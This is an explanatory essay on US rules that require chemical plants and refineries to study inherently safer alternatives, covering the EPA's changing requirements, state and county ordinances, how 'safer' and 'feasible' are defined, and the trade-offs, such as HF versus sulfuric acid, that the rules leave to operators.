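# Why duties to study safer alternatives changed little in chemical plants, and which of their failures recur in AI rules

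## What a duty to study safer alternatives requires

The company that runs a chemical plant, its operator, can either guard against a hazard or remove it. For example, a waterworks may disinfect drinking water with chlorine, a toxic gas that arrives under pressure in steel cylinders. The operator can install leak detectors, train the staff and hang breathing gear by the door. These add-on safeguards leave the chlorine on site and have to work on the day it escapes. The operator can instead switch to bleach, which also disinfects and leaves no chlorine cylinders to leak. Engineers call such a design inherently safer technology (IST) because it removes or shrinks the hazard itself. Bleach still corrodes, and it gives off chlorine if someone mixes it with acid, so the word is "safer" and not "safe".

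Since the late 1990s, several American rules have required refineries and chemical plants to look for inherently safer designs. Most let the operator decide whether any design it finds is feasible. Regulators have not settled whether this search makes plants safer. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted such a duty in 2017, repealed it in 2019, brought back a stronger version in 2024, and in 2026 proposed removing most of that version. Rules for advanced AI have begun to call for similar analyses from developers, so the chemical record is now relevant to AI rules too.

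### Removing hazards and ranking safeguards

The idea goes back to Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer who advised the company ICI on safety. In 1974 a cloud of cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, escaped from a plant at Flixborough in England and exploded, killing 28 people. Only a small part of the cyclohexane reacted on each pass through the plant, so the plant had to hold and recirculate a large amount. The usual response to such an accident was to add protective equipment. Kletz instead asked why the plant held so much cyclohexane, and he summed up his approach in the title of a 1978 paper, *What You Don't Have, Can't Leak*.

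Kletz and later engineers sorted the ways of doing this into four strategies, which the waterworks can illustrate. Minimising means holding less of the dangerous substance, such as keeping two cylinders in the store instead of twenty. Substituting means using something less dangerous, such as bleach. Moderating means using the substance under milder conditions, such as drawing the chlorine through the pipes under vacuum so that a cracked pipe sucks in air instead of leaking gas. Simplifying means building the process with fewer valves and connections, so that there are fewer places for a leak or a mistake.

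According to *Inherently Safer Practices*, a guide from Kern County Public Health in California, conventional safety practice depends on control systems, alarms and interlocks (devices that stop equipment automatically when something goes out of range), while inherently safer practice depends on chemistry and physics.

Few plants can do without add-on safeguards, so engineers rank safety measures in a hierarchy of controls: inherent, passive, active and procedural. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposed federal rule, defines each level. Inherent measures are the four strategies above. Passive measures are design features that work without human action, machinery or energy, such as a dike around a tank. Active measures, such as alarms and gas sensors, need power or moving parts to detect and respond to trouble. Procedural measures are practices that people have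 to follow, such as a startup checklist.

Safeguards are ranked by how much has to go right for them to work. A dike holds back a spill even during a power cut, while a sensor needs power and a checklist works only if the night shift follows it. The ranking is only a preference, though, and a well-maintained alarm may protect people better than a badly built dike.

The EPA calls a study that covers all four levels a safer technology and alternatives analysis (STAA). Because an STAA is broader than a search for inherently safer designs, an operator can fill it with sensors and checklists.

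### How strong the duty can be

Rules that require such a study differ in what they demand once the operator has done it. There are roughly four strengths.

- **Study.** The operator looks for safer alternatives and keeps a record. It may then do nothing, and it owes nobody an explanation.
- **Study and justify refusals.** The operator must also give written reasons for each alternative it turns down.
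- **Adopt what is feasible.** The operator must carry out the safer alternatives it finds unless they are infeasible.
- **Adopt at least one measure.** The operator must change something after each study, whatever it thinks of the other options.

An analysis-only mandate requires an operator to study safer alternatives, and sometimes to give written reasons for its decision, but not to adopt any of them. A duty to adopt feasible alternatives is legally much stronger. If a waterworks rejects bleach as a replacement for chlorine on poor grounds, a regulator enforcing an adoption duty can argue that the operator broke the law by keeping the chlorine. A regulator who can only demand reasons has to argue that they are missing or inadequate, and the remedy is a better report. The difference may be smaller in daily practice, because the operator normally writes the finding of infeasibility under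 both duties.

A duty to adopt at least one measure rules out doing nothing, but it is not clearly the strictest duty. An operator with five feasible improvements could stop after the first, which a duty to adopt every feasible measure would not allow.

EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2024), the current rule, combines duties of different strengths, and the agency's estimates give some idea of how much their costs differ. EPA put the initial studies at $18.5 million a year, the assessments of whether inherently safer options are practicable at $27.0 million, and the adoption of measures at $168.7 million (all at a 3% discount rate). Adoption accounts for nearly four fifths of the total, even though it is required of only some of the plants that must do the study. These figures are forecasts, but they fit the common-sense view that studying safer options costs less than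 changing a plant.

### The rules from Contra Costa County to the EPA

The table places the main rules on this scale.

| Rule | Plants covered | Strength of duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contra Costa County, 1998 | Refineries and chemical plants under county jurisdiction | Adopt what is feasible; document refusals (since 2000) | In force, with amendments |
| Richmond, California, 2001 | The same kinds of plant within the city | Same as the county | In force, with amendments |
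| New Jersey, 2005 | Chemical plants under the state's toxic-release law | Study and justify refusals | Overtaken by the 2008 rule |
| New Jersey, 2008 | All facilities under that law | Study and justify refusals | In force |
| California, 2017 | Refineries | Adopt what is feasible; justify refusals | In force |
| Federal, 2017 | Paper, petroleum and chemical manufacturing | Study, with a record of what is practicable | Repealed before it applied |
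| Federal, 2019 | None | No duty | Replaced in 2024 |
| Federal, 2024 | Petroleum and chemical manufacturing | Study for all; adopt at least one measure for some | Compliance due by May 10, 2027 |
| Federal, 2026 proposal | New processes in any industry | Study | Not final |

Contra Costa County, northeast of San Francisco, adopted the oldest of these rules, its *Industrial Safety Ordinance* (1998), in response to a series of accidents. *Applying Inherently Safer Systems*, a conference paper on the county's experience, describes three accidents that killed six people, and a release after which more than 20,000 people sought medical attention. The ordinance added local requirements to California's existing programme for preventing accidental releases and applied to four refineries and some smaller chemical plants. According to *Regulating Inherent Safety*, another conference paper, the ordinance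 made the county the first US jurisdiction to require both reviews of inherent safety and changes based on them.

On paper, the ordinance requires plants to adopt safer designs, unlike the mandates that require only analysis. *Inherently Safer Systems Analysis* (2024), guidance from Contra Costa Health, which enforces the ordinance, expects each plant to incorporate "the highest level of reliable hazard reduction to the greatest extent feasible". Read literally, this means that an operator who finds a feasible safer design and does not adopt it has not complied.

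*Applying Inherently Safer Systems* describes a weaker duty, mentioning only a requirement that plants "consider" inherently safer systems. An amendment in 2000, summarised in Contra Costa Health's history of the ordinance, made operators document in sufficient detail why a safer system was impractical. This is compatible with either a duty to adopt safer systems or a duty only to consider them. The stronger reading fits the guidance better, but the weaker description suggests how easily a duty to adopt safer systems can become a duty only to consider them.

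Richmond, a city in the county with its own municipal code, adopted the same requirements through Ordinance 42-01. The ordinance number suggests a date of 2001, but Contra Costa Health dates the adoption to 2002.

After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), the federal body that investigates chemical accidents, asked the county to strengthen its rules. According to the CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, the county should make plants that are choosing safeguards look for inherently safer systems and follow the hierarchy of controls as far as they feasibly can. The aim should be a risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a standard under which an operator keeps reducing risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. The CSB also wanted the analysis to start automatically with every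 hazard review and every process change, and before new construction, rebuilds and significant repairs. Without such triggers, even a strong duty has little effect, because a plant can replace a pipe without studying safer alternatives.

In 2005, as part of its measures against terrorism, New Jersey ordered chemical plants covered by its Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act to review inherently safer technology. In 2008 it extended the review to every facility under the Act, including waterworks with enough chlorine to be covered. The operator must report which alternatives it will adopt and explain in writing why it considers the others infeasible, but the state does not order it to adopt any. This is the clearest American case of a mandate that requires only analysis and has run for years.

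California's 2017 refinery rules are stricter. They require refineries to follow the hierarchy of controls in order, first eliminating hazards to the greatest extent feasible and only then using safeguards. An operator that rejects a recommendation from its own review team must justify the rejection in writing.

The federal duty has been less stable. It is part of the Risk Management Program, which the EPA created in the 1990s for sites that hold more than a threshold quantity of listed substances. In 2024 the EPA counted about 11,740 sites that file plans under the program, including refineries, waterworks and cold stores. The agency sorts their processes into three levels. Program 3 is the most demanding level and covers most of the chemical industry. Operators of Program 3 processes must carry out a process hazard analysis (PHA), a team study of what can go wrong and what prevents it,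 and renew it at least every five years. The EPA added the search for safer alternatives to this existing study.

The EPA first imposed this duty in its *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2017). The rule required paper, petroleum and chemical manufacturers to carry out a safer technology and alternatives analysis (STAA) and record whether any inherently safer option they identified was practicable. They did not have to adopt one. According to *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, compliance was due in 2021 and 2022, but the EPA withdrew the duty in December 2019. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2019) argued for improving compliance at a subset of facilities instead. The agency relied partly on accident statistics from places with similar rules, but later judged those statistics too limited to support a conclusion.

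The 2024 rule went further than the 2017 rule. According to EPA's summary, it requires a safer technologies and alternatives analysis (STAA) for all Program 3 processes in petroleum and chemical manufacturing. Some plants must also assess whether inherently safer designs are practicable and then adopt at least one measure. These are plants within a mile of another such site, plants that have had a reportable accident since their last process hazard analysis (PHA), and refineries that use hydrogen fluoride, a highly toxic acid, for alkylation.

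The adoption clause does not require an inherently safer design. A plant can also satisfy it with a single passive measure, or with a combination of active and procedural measures that reduces risk at least as much as a passive one would. A refinery could therefore meet the strongest federal duty ever written on this subject by building a wall, or by adding sensors and a new procedure, and keep all its hydrogen fluoride. That may still be a real improvement, but Kletz wanted plants to remove or reduce the hazard itself.

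### Where the federal rule stands in December 2026

On February 24, 2026, the EPA proposed to undo most of this. Existing plants would no longer have to carry out an STAA, assess practicability or adopt anything. Only newly designed and built Program 3 processes would need a study, and nothing further would be required of them. The proposal is wider than the 2024 rule in one respect, because it would apply to new processes in any industry. The waterworks does not have to do an STAA under the 2024 rule, because it makes neither chemicals nor petroleum products, but a new chlorine process there could be covered by the proposal if it counted as Program 3.

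EPA accepts that examining safer alternatives has value, but argues that the duty costs a lot, that many plants already run effective prevention programmes, and that no specific data show that the requirement prevents accidents. Beveridge & Diamond report that industry groups had also argued that the analysis is much more useful at the design stage than in an existing plant, where the technology may be prohibitively expensive to alter. This is partly right, because changing a design is cheaper than changing a plant that has already been built. But existing plants may still have safer options, as the waterworks did when it could switch to bleach without rebuilding. Kern County Public Health advises operators that a process can become inherently safer at any time in its life, and that any modification to a unit is an opportunity to make it safer.

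No final rule appears to have been issued by early December 2026. The public comment period ended on May 11 and drew about 31,000 comments, according to Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Proposed to Revise Its Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). In August, the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule late in the year, in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026). The Atlanta Focal's *EPA Proposal Could Weaken Chemical Safety Transparency Two Years After BioLab Fire* (2026), a local news report, still described the change as a proposal on November 12.

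Until one does, the 2024 duties stand, and operators must comply by May 10, 2027. States and industry groups have challenged the 2024 rule in court, but the court put those cases on hold in March 2025 while the EPA reconsidered the rule. A refinery counting on repeal therefore has about five months left before the deadline.

The EPA repealed its first version of the requirement before the compliance dates, and the dates for its second have not arrived, so no general federal rule has yet required any plant to complete an STAA. Evidence on whether such duties work therefore has to come from Contra Costa County, Richmond, New Jersey and California.

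### Where such a duty might fail

An operator could meet most of these duties without changing the plant, for five suspected reasons. The operator usually decides what counts as feasible and would also have to pay for a safer design. Cost can rule out a safer design early, because the price of new equipment is easier to put in a report than the value of preventing an accident. Few of the rules set a benchmark, so the operator can often choose what its plant has to be safer than. Regulators may have too few people who know a given process well enough to dispute the operator's claims. And documentation can become an end in itself, so that a complete file passes for compliance even if the plant has not changed.

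## Choosing what "safer" is measured against

In 2010 the US Department of Homeland Security wanted a definition of inherently safer technology that would let people numerically compare different ways of making, moving and storing a chemical and select the safest. It gave the job to the Center for Chemical Process Safety, a body within the American Institute of Chemical Engineers whose members are companies. The resulting *Definition for Inherently Safer Technology in Production, Transportation, Storage, and Use* (2010), whose final draft Kletz endorsed, contains no numerical measure. Under this definition, a technology is inherently safer only in comparison with another, and only after someone has stated the hazard, its location and the people it could harm.

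The claim that bleach is inherently safer than chlorine is incomplete. A complete version would be that, for people who live near a waterworks, bleach is inherently safer than chlorine in cylinders when the hazard is a toxic gas cloud. Bleach may or may not be safer for the workers who handle it.

The Center for Chemical Process Safety gives an example in which two groups would, with good reason, rank the same options in opposite order. A plant can receive ten tons of a toxic gas in ten one-ton cylinders or in a single ten-ton truck. People who live several miles away should prefer the cylinders, because the largest possible release is much smaller. The workers who connect the containers should prefer the truck, because they would make one connection instead of ten.

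Federal accident investigators take the same view. The CSB's *Interim Investigation Report Chevron Richmond Refinery Fire* (2013), a draft for public comment, says a technology is inherently safer only in comparison with a different technology and for a specific hazard or risk. For this reason, the CSB wants operators to carry out and document a comprehensive hazard analysis that covers injuries, environmental harm and lost production.

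Without that wider analysis, an operator can reduce one risk in a way that increases another or moves the original risk elsewhere, which is known as risk shifting. This can happen even when a design removes a hazard completely. For example, water-based paint removes the fire hazard of solvent-based paint, but it may still be hazardous in other ways.

### Three choices and who bears the risk

The best-known dispute is about alkylation, in which a refinery uses a strong acid to turn light hydrocarbons into alkylate, a high-octane ingredient of gasoline. Some refineries use hydrofluoric acid (HF) and others use sulfuric acid. According to EPA, HF is lethal at 30 parts per million. It also evaporates readily, so a leak can drift over nearby houses. Sulfuric acid burns anyone it touches but barely evaporates. Purdue Chemical Engineering's *Inherently Safer Design Via. Chemical Substitution* (2022),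 a university course report, says that sulfuric acid greatly reduces the potential for a vapour cloud but brings risks of its own.

One of those risks comes from quantity, because the process consumes much more sulfuric acid than HF for each barrel of alkylate. *Solid-acid alkylation process development is at crucial stage*, an older trade article in Oil & Gas Journal, puts the acid traffic at about 100 tons a day for a plant that makes 10,000 barrels a day, or five truckloads if each truck carries 20 tons. Switching to sulfuric acid would protect people around the refinery from a toxic cloud but expose drivers, the workers who unload the trucks and people along the road to larger amounts of corrosive acid.

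The size of that shifted risk depends on how often trucks spill and how many people a spill can reach. *Frequency estimates for transport-related hydrofluoric and sulfuric acid release scenarios*, a study of four refineries and a chemical plant in the Los Angeles area, estimated how often releases would occur with the refineries' existing acid and after a switch. Frequency alone is not enough to compare the acids, because a sulfuric acid spill on a road mainly endangers people close to the truck, while HF can reach people much farther away. A refinery could also regenerate its used sulfuric acid on site, an option that South Coast AQMD's *Alkylation Technology Study* covers alongside transport and the risk of a release. That would reduce truck trips, but the refinery would have to run another plant containing hot sulfur gases.

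AFPM (2023), the refiners' trade association, concludes that "neither technology is inherently safer", referring to the HF and sulfuric acid processes. This is defensible for all hazards taken together, but it has the same flaw as a blanket claim that one process is safer, which is that it doesn't specify a hazard. Sulfuric acid is inherently safer when the hazard is a toxic cloud over a neighbourhood, while HF is probably safer when the hazard is acid on the road, at least by volume. Neither acid removes the fire hazard, because both processes hold large amounts of flammable hydrocarbons.

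Many food plants and cold stores use ammonia as a refrigerant. It is toxic, so a large leak endangers the workers first and then the neighbours. The New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *Inherently Safer Technology (IST) Implementation Summary/Update* (2022) lists the reasons operators gave for keeping it. Several rejected fluorocarbon refrigerants because these gases warm the climate or damage the ozone layer. Others identified carbon dioxide as a possible replacement, either alone or in a cascade system with ammonia, but rejected it because of the cost and because it could bring new hazards. Carbon dioxide runs at higher pressure and can suffocate people in a closed room.

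A fluorocarbon leak does a little harm to everyone on earth, and a carbon dioxide leak mostly threatens workers indoors. For someone who lives next to a cold store, either refrigerant would almost certainly be safer than ammonia.

The climate objection is serious, but it does not concern the hazard that New Jersey's rule singles out. The New Jersey Administrative Code's *Inherently safer technology review* requires operators to look for alternatives that minimise or eliminate the potential release of an "extraordinarily hazardous substance", the state's term for the chemicals it regulates. By that measure, a fluorocarbon system is safer than an ammonia system because it contains no ammonia. The rule lets the operator weigh environmental factors, including the climate, later, when it judges whether the alternative is feasible.

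The third choice is between two kinds of steel. Sulfur compounds in crude oil gradually thin hot steel pipes, a process called sulfidation corrosion. Chromium in the steel slows it. After a corroded carbon-steel pipe caused the 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, the company rebuilt the line in 9-chrome, a steel with 9% chromium. Stainless steel, with 18%, is nearly 15 times more resistant to this corrosion, according to the CSB. The agency suggested that a full review might have identified stainless steel as inherently safer than 9-chrome "with respect to sulfidation corrosion".

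The refinery said stainless steel should not be used there because it was vulnerable to chloride stress corrosion cracking, in which chlorides crack metal under tension. This was the refinery's position, not a CSB finding. Such a crack can go through a pipe with little loss of thickness, so inspectors who measure only wall thickness could miss it. Chevron's El Segundo refinery, which has a nearly identical crude unit, had installed stainless steel in part of the corresponding line in about 2001. That makes a general objection to stainless steel hard to sustain, but chloride levels could differ between the two sites or between sections of one line.

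With the pipe, the same people bear the risk under both options, since workers and neighbours would face a fire whether it thinned or cracked. An engineer could measure chloride, temperature and stress to find out which failure is more likely in that particular pipe. Of the three choices, only this one could be mostly settled by better data. With the acids or refrigerants, someone would still have to decide how to weigh a neighbour's safety against a driver's, or against the climate.

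### How an index puts hazards on one scale

Engineers have tried to make such comparisons with inherent-safety indices, which turn the properties of a process into a score. Heikkilä (2000), in *An index-based approach for the evaluation of inherent safety*, describes one for the early stage of design, when engineers make the main decisions about a process. Its chemical half covers the heat the reactions give off, flammability, explosiveness, toxicity, corrosiveness and how the chemicals might react with one another. Its process half covers the inventory (how much material the plant holds), temperature, pressure, and the safety of the equipment and process structure. The analyst scores each item and adds up the points, and a lower total means a safer design.

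An alkylation unit that uses HF would score badly for toxicity, and one that uses sulfuric acid would score better. But none of these items covers transport or the number of people living nearby, so the daily truckloads of sulfuric acid would not count against the sulfuric acid unit. An index like this can help a designer choose between two reactions on paper, which is its purpose, but it cannot show which design is safer for a particular town.

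Adding up points also requires judging how much each hazard matters. The Center for Chemical Process Safety notes that combining fires, explosions, poisoning and environmental damage into a single number takes weights, and that experts have no agreed method for doing this. Even a plain sum is weighted, because it counts a point of toxicity the same as a point of corrosion.

The following example is an illustration with invented scores. Two designs make the same product, and a higher score means a greater hazard.

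| Hazard | Who bears it | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic cloud | Neighbours | 8 | 3 |
| Spill in transport | Drivers and people along the road | 2 | 7 |
| Injury during handling | Workers | 3 | 5 |
| Total with equal weights | | 13 | 15 |
| Total with the toxic cloud counted twice | | 21 | 18 |

With equal weights, Design A is safer. If the analyst counts the toxic cloud twice, Design B is safer, although neither plant has changed. Let *w* be the weight on the toxic cloud and keep the other weights at 1. Design A then scores 8*w* + 5 and Design B scores 3*w* + 12, so the totals are equal at *w* = 1.4. An operator who prefers Design A only needs to keep the weight below 1.4, and few readers of the finished report would notice the difference between 1.3 and 1.5.

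Weights do not always matter. Suppose a third design, C, scored 3 for the toxic cloud, 2 for transport and 3 for handling. It would be no worse than A on any hazard and better on one, so no set of positive weights could make A the safer design. An analyst should check for such a design before arguing about weights. If there is none, the report can show the separate scores and the tipping point, so a reviewer can see how much the result depends on the weights. The Center for Chemical Process Safety suggests a similar alternative to a single number, which is to rank the options separately for each characteristic and then use decision analysis for the specific case.

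There is some evidence that a production route which scores better on safety, health or environmental impact often scores better on the others too. In *Inherent EHS Considerations in Process Development*, Hassim, Grönlund and Hurme applied 12 indices to different ways of making methyl methacrylate, a raw material for acrylic plastic. Safety scores tracked both environmental and health scores fairly closely (R² = 0.78, meaning one score accounts for 78% of the variation in the other). Health and environmental scores agreed less well. The study covers only one product, and indices built from the same data will tend to agree anyway.

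Operators can also choose which index to use. *Development of an inherent system safety index (ISSI)*, by Sultana and Haugen, proposes a newer one and describes several existing types, some based on a process's properties and others on its risks. New Jersey lets operators use "any available" method of analysis, so an operator could try several and report the one that favours its present plant.

### The present plant, the norm, the best design or no plant

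Even with an agreed hazard and an agreed score, the result depends on the comparator, which is the design, system or level of risk against which something is called safer. At Richmond, the 9-chrome pipe is clearly safer against sulfidation than the carbon steel it replaced. It is about average by the industry norm, because Chevron's own guidelines for new construction already recommended 9-chrome for hot, high-sulfur lines. It is worse than stainless steel, the most resistant of the three materials, and like any pipe full of hot oil, it is more hazardous than having no crude unit at all.

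It is easiest to show that an alternative is safer by comparing it with the present plant, and the worse the plant, the easier this is. An operator that has neglected its pipes for twenty years can report a long list of improvements, while a well-run plant that has already made them may have none left to report. The length of the list is therefore a poor measure of how safe either plant is.

When safety is measured against the industry norm, operators don't have to try untested processes, and plants that have fallen behind stand out. But if most of an industry uses the same dangerous process, that process becomes the norm.

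The best available design is a stricter comparator if someone other than the operator decides what counts as available. EPA lists three potentially safer alternatives to HF that refineries have successfully implemented: sulfuric acid, ionic liquids (salts that are liquid at low temperatures) and solid catalysts. *Critical Considerations*, a paper hosted by the trade association AFPM, counts fewer than ten ionic-liquid units worldwide and two solid-catalyst units, both in China. It concludes that many refineries would see sulfuric acid as the only commercially proven alternative. Refineries have good reason to be cautious about an unfamiliar process, but if they all wait for a longer operating record elsewhere, that record will grow very slowly.

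One industry document treats the newer catalysts as unproven and the other denies that sulfuric acid is inherently safer, so by their account a refinery has no safer alternative to HF. AFPM adds that no refinery has ever converted an HF unit to sulfuric acid. This matters for feasibility and cost, but it is not evidence about which acid is more dangerous.

An operator can also change the comparison by making its existing process safer. In Oil & Gas Journal's *Alkylation safe major topic at oil gas journal seminar*, Joel Maness of Mobil said that modified HF would pose less risk to the community than a switch to sulfuric acid. Modified HF contains an additive that makes the acid less likely to form a cloud. Mobil had also installed devices such as water sprays and a system to evacuate the acid. These changes may have made the HF unit much safer, but Maness was comparing the risk that remains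 after safeguards, while inherent safety concerns the hazard before them. A fair comparison of remaining risk would also have to assume the best available safeguards for the sulfuric acid plant.

The last comparator is having no such process at all. An article from AIChE, the chemical engineers' institute, argues that designers can never eliminate or reduce hazards unless they challenge the need for hazardous materials. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) notes that a string trimmer cuts grass without a mower's spinning blade, and that sheep might be safer still. In that example, having no process would mean letting the grass grow.

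This comparator is useful because the operator has to say what the process is for, but it can also mislead. A refinery that closes its alkylation unit and buys alkylate may only move the HF to another town. A waterworks that stopped disinfecting would have no chlorine to leak, but its customers would catch diseases from the water.

New Jersey's rule does not specify what alternatives must be safer than. Operators have to identify "available" alternatives and, at each update, consider technologies developed since their last review, which suggests comparing the plant with the best available design. But the measures they report are those "additional" to what the plant already has, so in practice the baseline is the present plant.

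### Reliability upgrades as inherently safer technology

New Jersey requires every review to cover four principles. Three correspond roughly to minimising, substituting and moderating. The fourth is to design equipment and processes so as "to minimize the potential for equipment failure and human error". It replaces simplifying and is much broader. Downes, in a paper about Honeywell's use of inherently safer technology, also counts designs that tolerate operating errors as simplifying. But New Jersey's wording goes further, because under it a more reliable part counts even if the plant stays just as complicated.

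Almost any upgrade can qualify as inherently safer technology, because good maintenance almost always makes equipment less likely to fail. The measures that the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection lists under that name include alarms, leak detectors, backup power, interlocks, computer controls, uniform pipe labels and a foam system triggered by a flame detector. One waterworks installed a scrubber that cleans the air when detectors in the chlorine room sense a leak. These are add-on safeguards. The scrubber, for example, does not remove the chlorine stored in the room.

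Some of the listed measures have a better claim to being inherently safer. Pumps without seals remove a place where leaks start, and taking out unnecessary pipes simplifies a plant. Better metallurgy is a less clear case, although the CSB counts corrosion-resistant pipe as a possible inherently safer choice. Swapping heat exchangers for "more reliable equivalents" is harder to distinguish from routine replacement.

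The Center for Chemical Process Safety also accepts the fourth principle, counting designs that reduce human error and equipment failure, and admits that there is no clear boundary between inherent safety and other strategies. But it adds a limit that New Jersey's rule lacks: the improvement has to come from the design of the equipment and process, not from add-on safety devices. For example, if too much of an ingredient could cause a runaway reaction, a feed tank that holds only the right amount would qualify because it makes the error harder to commit, but an alarm that sounds when someone adds too much would not. Contra Costa County's ordinance draws a similar line, defining inherently safer systems as changes to a process "rather than adding external layers of protection". Even the slides for New Jersey's own workshop on the rule, *IST workshop concepts methodologies* (Moore, 2008), describe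 an inherently safer process as safer "because of its very nature".

The first principle, like the fourth, is loosely worded. It refers to reducing the amount of a substance "that potentially may be released", whereas engineers normally speak of using or holding less of it. An automatic shutoff valve reduces the amount that may escape in a leak, so an operator could list it under the first principle and leave the storage tank as full as before.

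Many of these upgrades probably prevent accidents, and a plant should have them. But if a leak detector and the removal of a chlorine tank are each recorded as one inherently safer measure, an operator can adopt a measure in every review without ever reducing the hazard. A reviewer can guard against this by asking whether each measure would still make the plant safer if the power failed and nobody responded.

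### Whether contradictory answers defeat the duty

One reason EPA gives in its 2026 proposal for dropping part of the duty is that what counts as "safer" depends on the risk being studied, such as technical failure, natural disaster, human error or sabotage. The agency expects that studies of the same process for different risks would often yield "different, and perhaps contradictory, results". An option that is practicable for one risk may not reduce overall risk the most, and may increase another risk. Judging practicability includes weighing these trade-offs, but the agency says this weighing "lacks clarity for compliance".

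The cylinders and the truck show that the description is accurate. An operator who must assess whether a safer design is "practicable", without being told whose safety counts, cannot know whether an inspector will accept the answer. But the answers contradict each other only if someone treats them as answers to the same question. A rule can remove much of the uncertainty by specifying in advance which hazard to reduce and how to measure it.

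Under the EPA's programme, operators already estimate how far a worst-case toxic release could travel before it thins to a set concentration. According to data the agency cited in 2024, nine out of ten of these distances are within six miles. A rule could define "safer" as a shorter worst-case distance, or as fewer people living within it. On that measure, one-ton cylinders would rank as safer than the ten-ton truck, and sulfuric acid as safer than HF. Two competent analysts with the same data should reach the same ranking, and an inspector could check it.

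A fixed metric also has drawbacks. A worst-case distance omits the risk to workers who make ten connections instead of one, and to drivers who bring the extra acid. An operator could also divide one large tank into many small ones, which would shorten the distance but add valves that might leak. A rule could limit this by requiring separate scores for a few other hazards, such as injuries to workers and spills in transport, and capping how much worse each may become. Someone would still have to set the caps, and national figures would suit some sites badly. But a regulator would then make the choice in public, rather than an operator making it in a file, as happens under the present rules. The Center for Chemical Process Safety comes close to this view when it says that society must ultimately decide which hazards to manage mainly through inherently safer design.

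The EPA also objected that a new design can introduce hazards that nobody recognises during the study. Fixing the metric would not solve this, because people can only score hazards they have thought of. The objection is a good reason to examine a replacement process as carefully as the old one, and perhaps to try it first on a small scale. It is a weaker reason to stop looking for alternatives, since the old process also has hazards, some of which the operator already knows about.

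The EPA does not apply its argument consistently either. It would keep the study for new processes, where guarding against sabotage, earthquakes and human error can call for different designs, just as it can in an old plant. It also asks for comments on requiring a practicability assessment for new processes, and expects this to add little burden because designers probably do one already. If designers can weigh these trade-offs, operators of existing plants can too.

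## Deciding whether an alternative is feasible

A waterworks that accepts that bleach is safer than chlorine for its neighbours can still keep the chlorine if it finds that switching is not feasible. Some clause of this kind is necessary, because ordering plants to install equipment that doesn't work would make nobody safer. But the American definitions of "feasible" cover much more than whether equipment works. The operator also makes the first judgment of feasibility, and sometimes the only one.

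### Four definitions and who applies them

The New Jersey Administrative Code counts an alternative as feasible if it is "capable of being accomplished in a successful manner", taking into account five kinds of factor. The other definitions are similar. Contra Costa County's *Risk Management* (the current text of the Industrial Safety Ordinance) adds that success must come within a reasonable period of time. So does the state's refinery rule, the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*. The EPA calls its test "practicability" and also considers risks that a change would transfer elsewhere. None of the definitions specifies whether success means only that the new equipment works, or also that it pays for itself.

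The rules differ more in who has to convince whom.

| | New Jersey | EPA, 2024 rule | Contra Costa County and Richmond | California refineries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factors | Environmental, public health and safety, legal, technological, economic | Technological, environmental, legal, social, economic | Economic, environmental, legal, social, technological | Health, safety, economic, environmental, legal, social, technological |
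| Who decides first | The operator's team of experts | The operator | The operator | A team that includes a worker from the process, then the operator |
| Evidence for a refusal | Qualitative and quantitative evaluation of the factors | Documented reasons, not cost alone | "Meaningful detail", not cost alone | Written demonstration, not cost alone |
| Operator's burden | Explain | Satisfy the agency | Satisfy the county | Show that a permitted ground applies |
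| Who can overrule | Nobody, under this section of the code | The agency can reject the finding but not pick the technology | The county health department, with appeal to elected officials | Nobody beforehand; the state can demand the file and issue a citation |

New Jersey requires the operator to support each refusal with an evaluation of all five factors and to send the report to the state. But the section sets no standard for how convincing the evaluation must be, and it does not give the state power to replace the operator's finding with its own.

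In Contra Costa County the operator does have to show "to the department's satisfaction" that the safer system is not feasible, and its evidence cannot rely solely on reduced profits or increased costs. The department can require changes to the plant's safety programme, and the operator or any other person can then appeal to the county's board of supervisors. But a clause near the end of the ordinance makes discretionary any action that the text says the department "shall" take, so the department does not have to check the operator's evidence.

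The EPA took a similar approach in 2024. According to Primatech's *EPA RMP Rule 2024 Amendments*, a consultancy's summary, an operator that finds a measure impracticable must document this to the satisfaction of the implementing agency (the EPA or a state acting in its place). For a refusal to be reasonable, the EPA expects the operator to have reviewed cost, risk reduction, risk transfer, employee input and engineering. It requires a formal practicability assessment only for inherently safer designs, because it assumes operators already judge the practicability of other measures in their hazard analyses. Oddly, this means that inherently safer design, the option at the top of the hierarchy of controls, has to pass a formal test that a new alarm or checklist does not.

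In California, a team that includes at least one employee who currently works on the process makes recommendations. The refinery can reject a recommendation only if the analysis contains material factual errors, or if the recommendation is irrelevant to process safety or infeasible for reasons other than cost alone. The refinery must send each rejection to the team for comment and keep any written comments, but it makes the final decision. An inspector who later reads the file should therefore find any written objections from the team alongside the company's reasons.

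A refinery can use the word "feasible" to avoid or delay a change at three points. The team has to recommend inherent safety only to the greatest extent feasible. The company can then reject the recommendation as infeasible. If the company accepts it, it can still miss the deadline if it shows in writing that meeting the deadline is infeasible, but it must then provide interim safeguards.

This rule may change. The Western States Petroleum Association, which represents refiners, sued over it in 2019 and alleged, among other things, that it was not clear enough. In a settlement, the state agreed to propose amendments, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations (2025). The department's *Notice of Public Hearing* describes them as clarifications that will streamline compliance. BlueGreen Alliance's *BGA Comments on WSPA PSM Amendments* (2025) says they will make refineries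 less safe. The alliance is a coalition of unions and environmental groups that helped negotiate the original rule. The department set a public hearing for January 15, 2026, and lists no effective date.

### How a list of factors becomes a list of vetoes

All four definitions require the operator to consider several factors, but none weights them or explains what to do when they conflict. The natural reading is that the operator should balance them, so that a large gain in safety could outweigh some extra cost. But an operator can also treat each factor as a separate test and reject any option that fails one.

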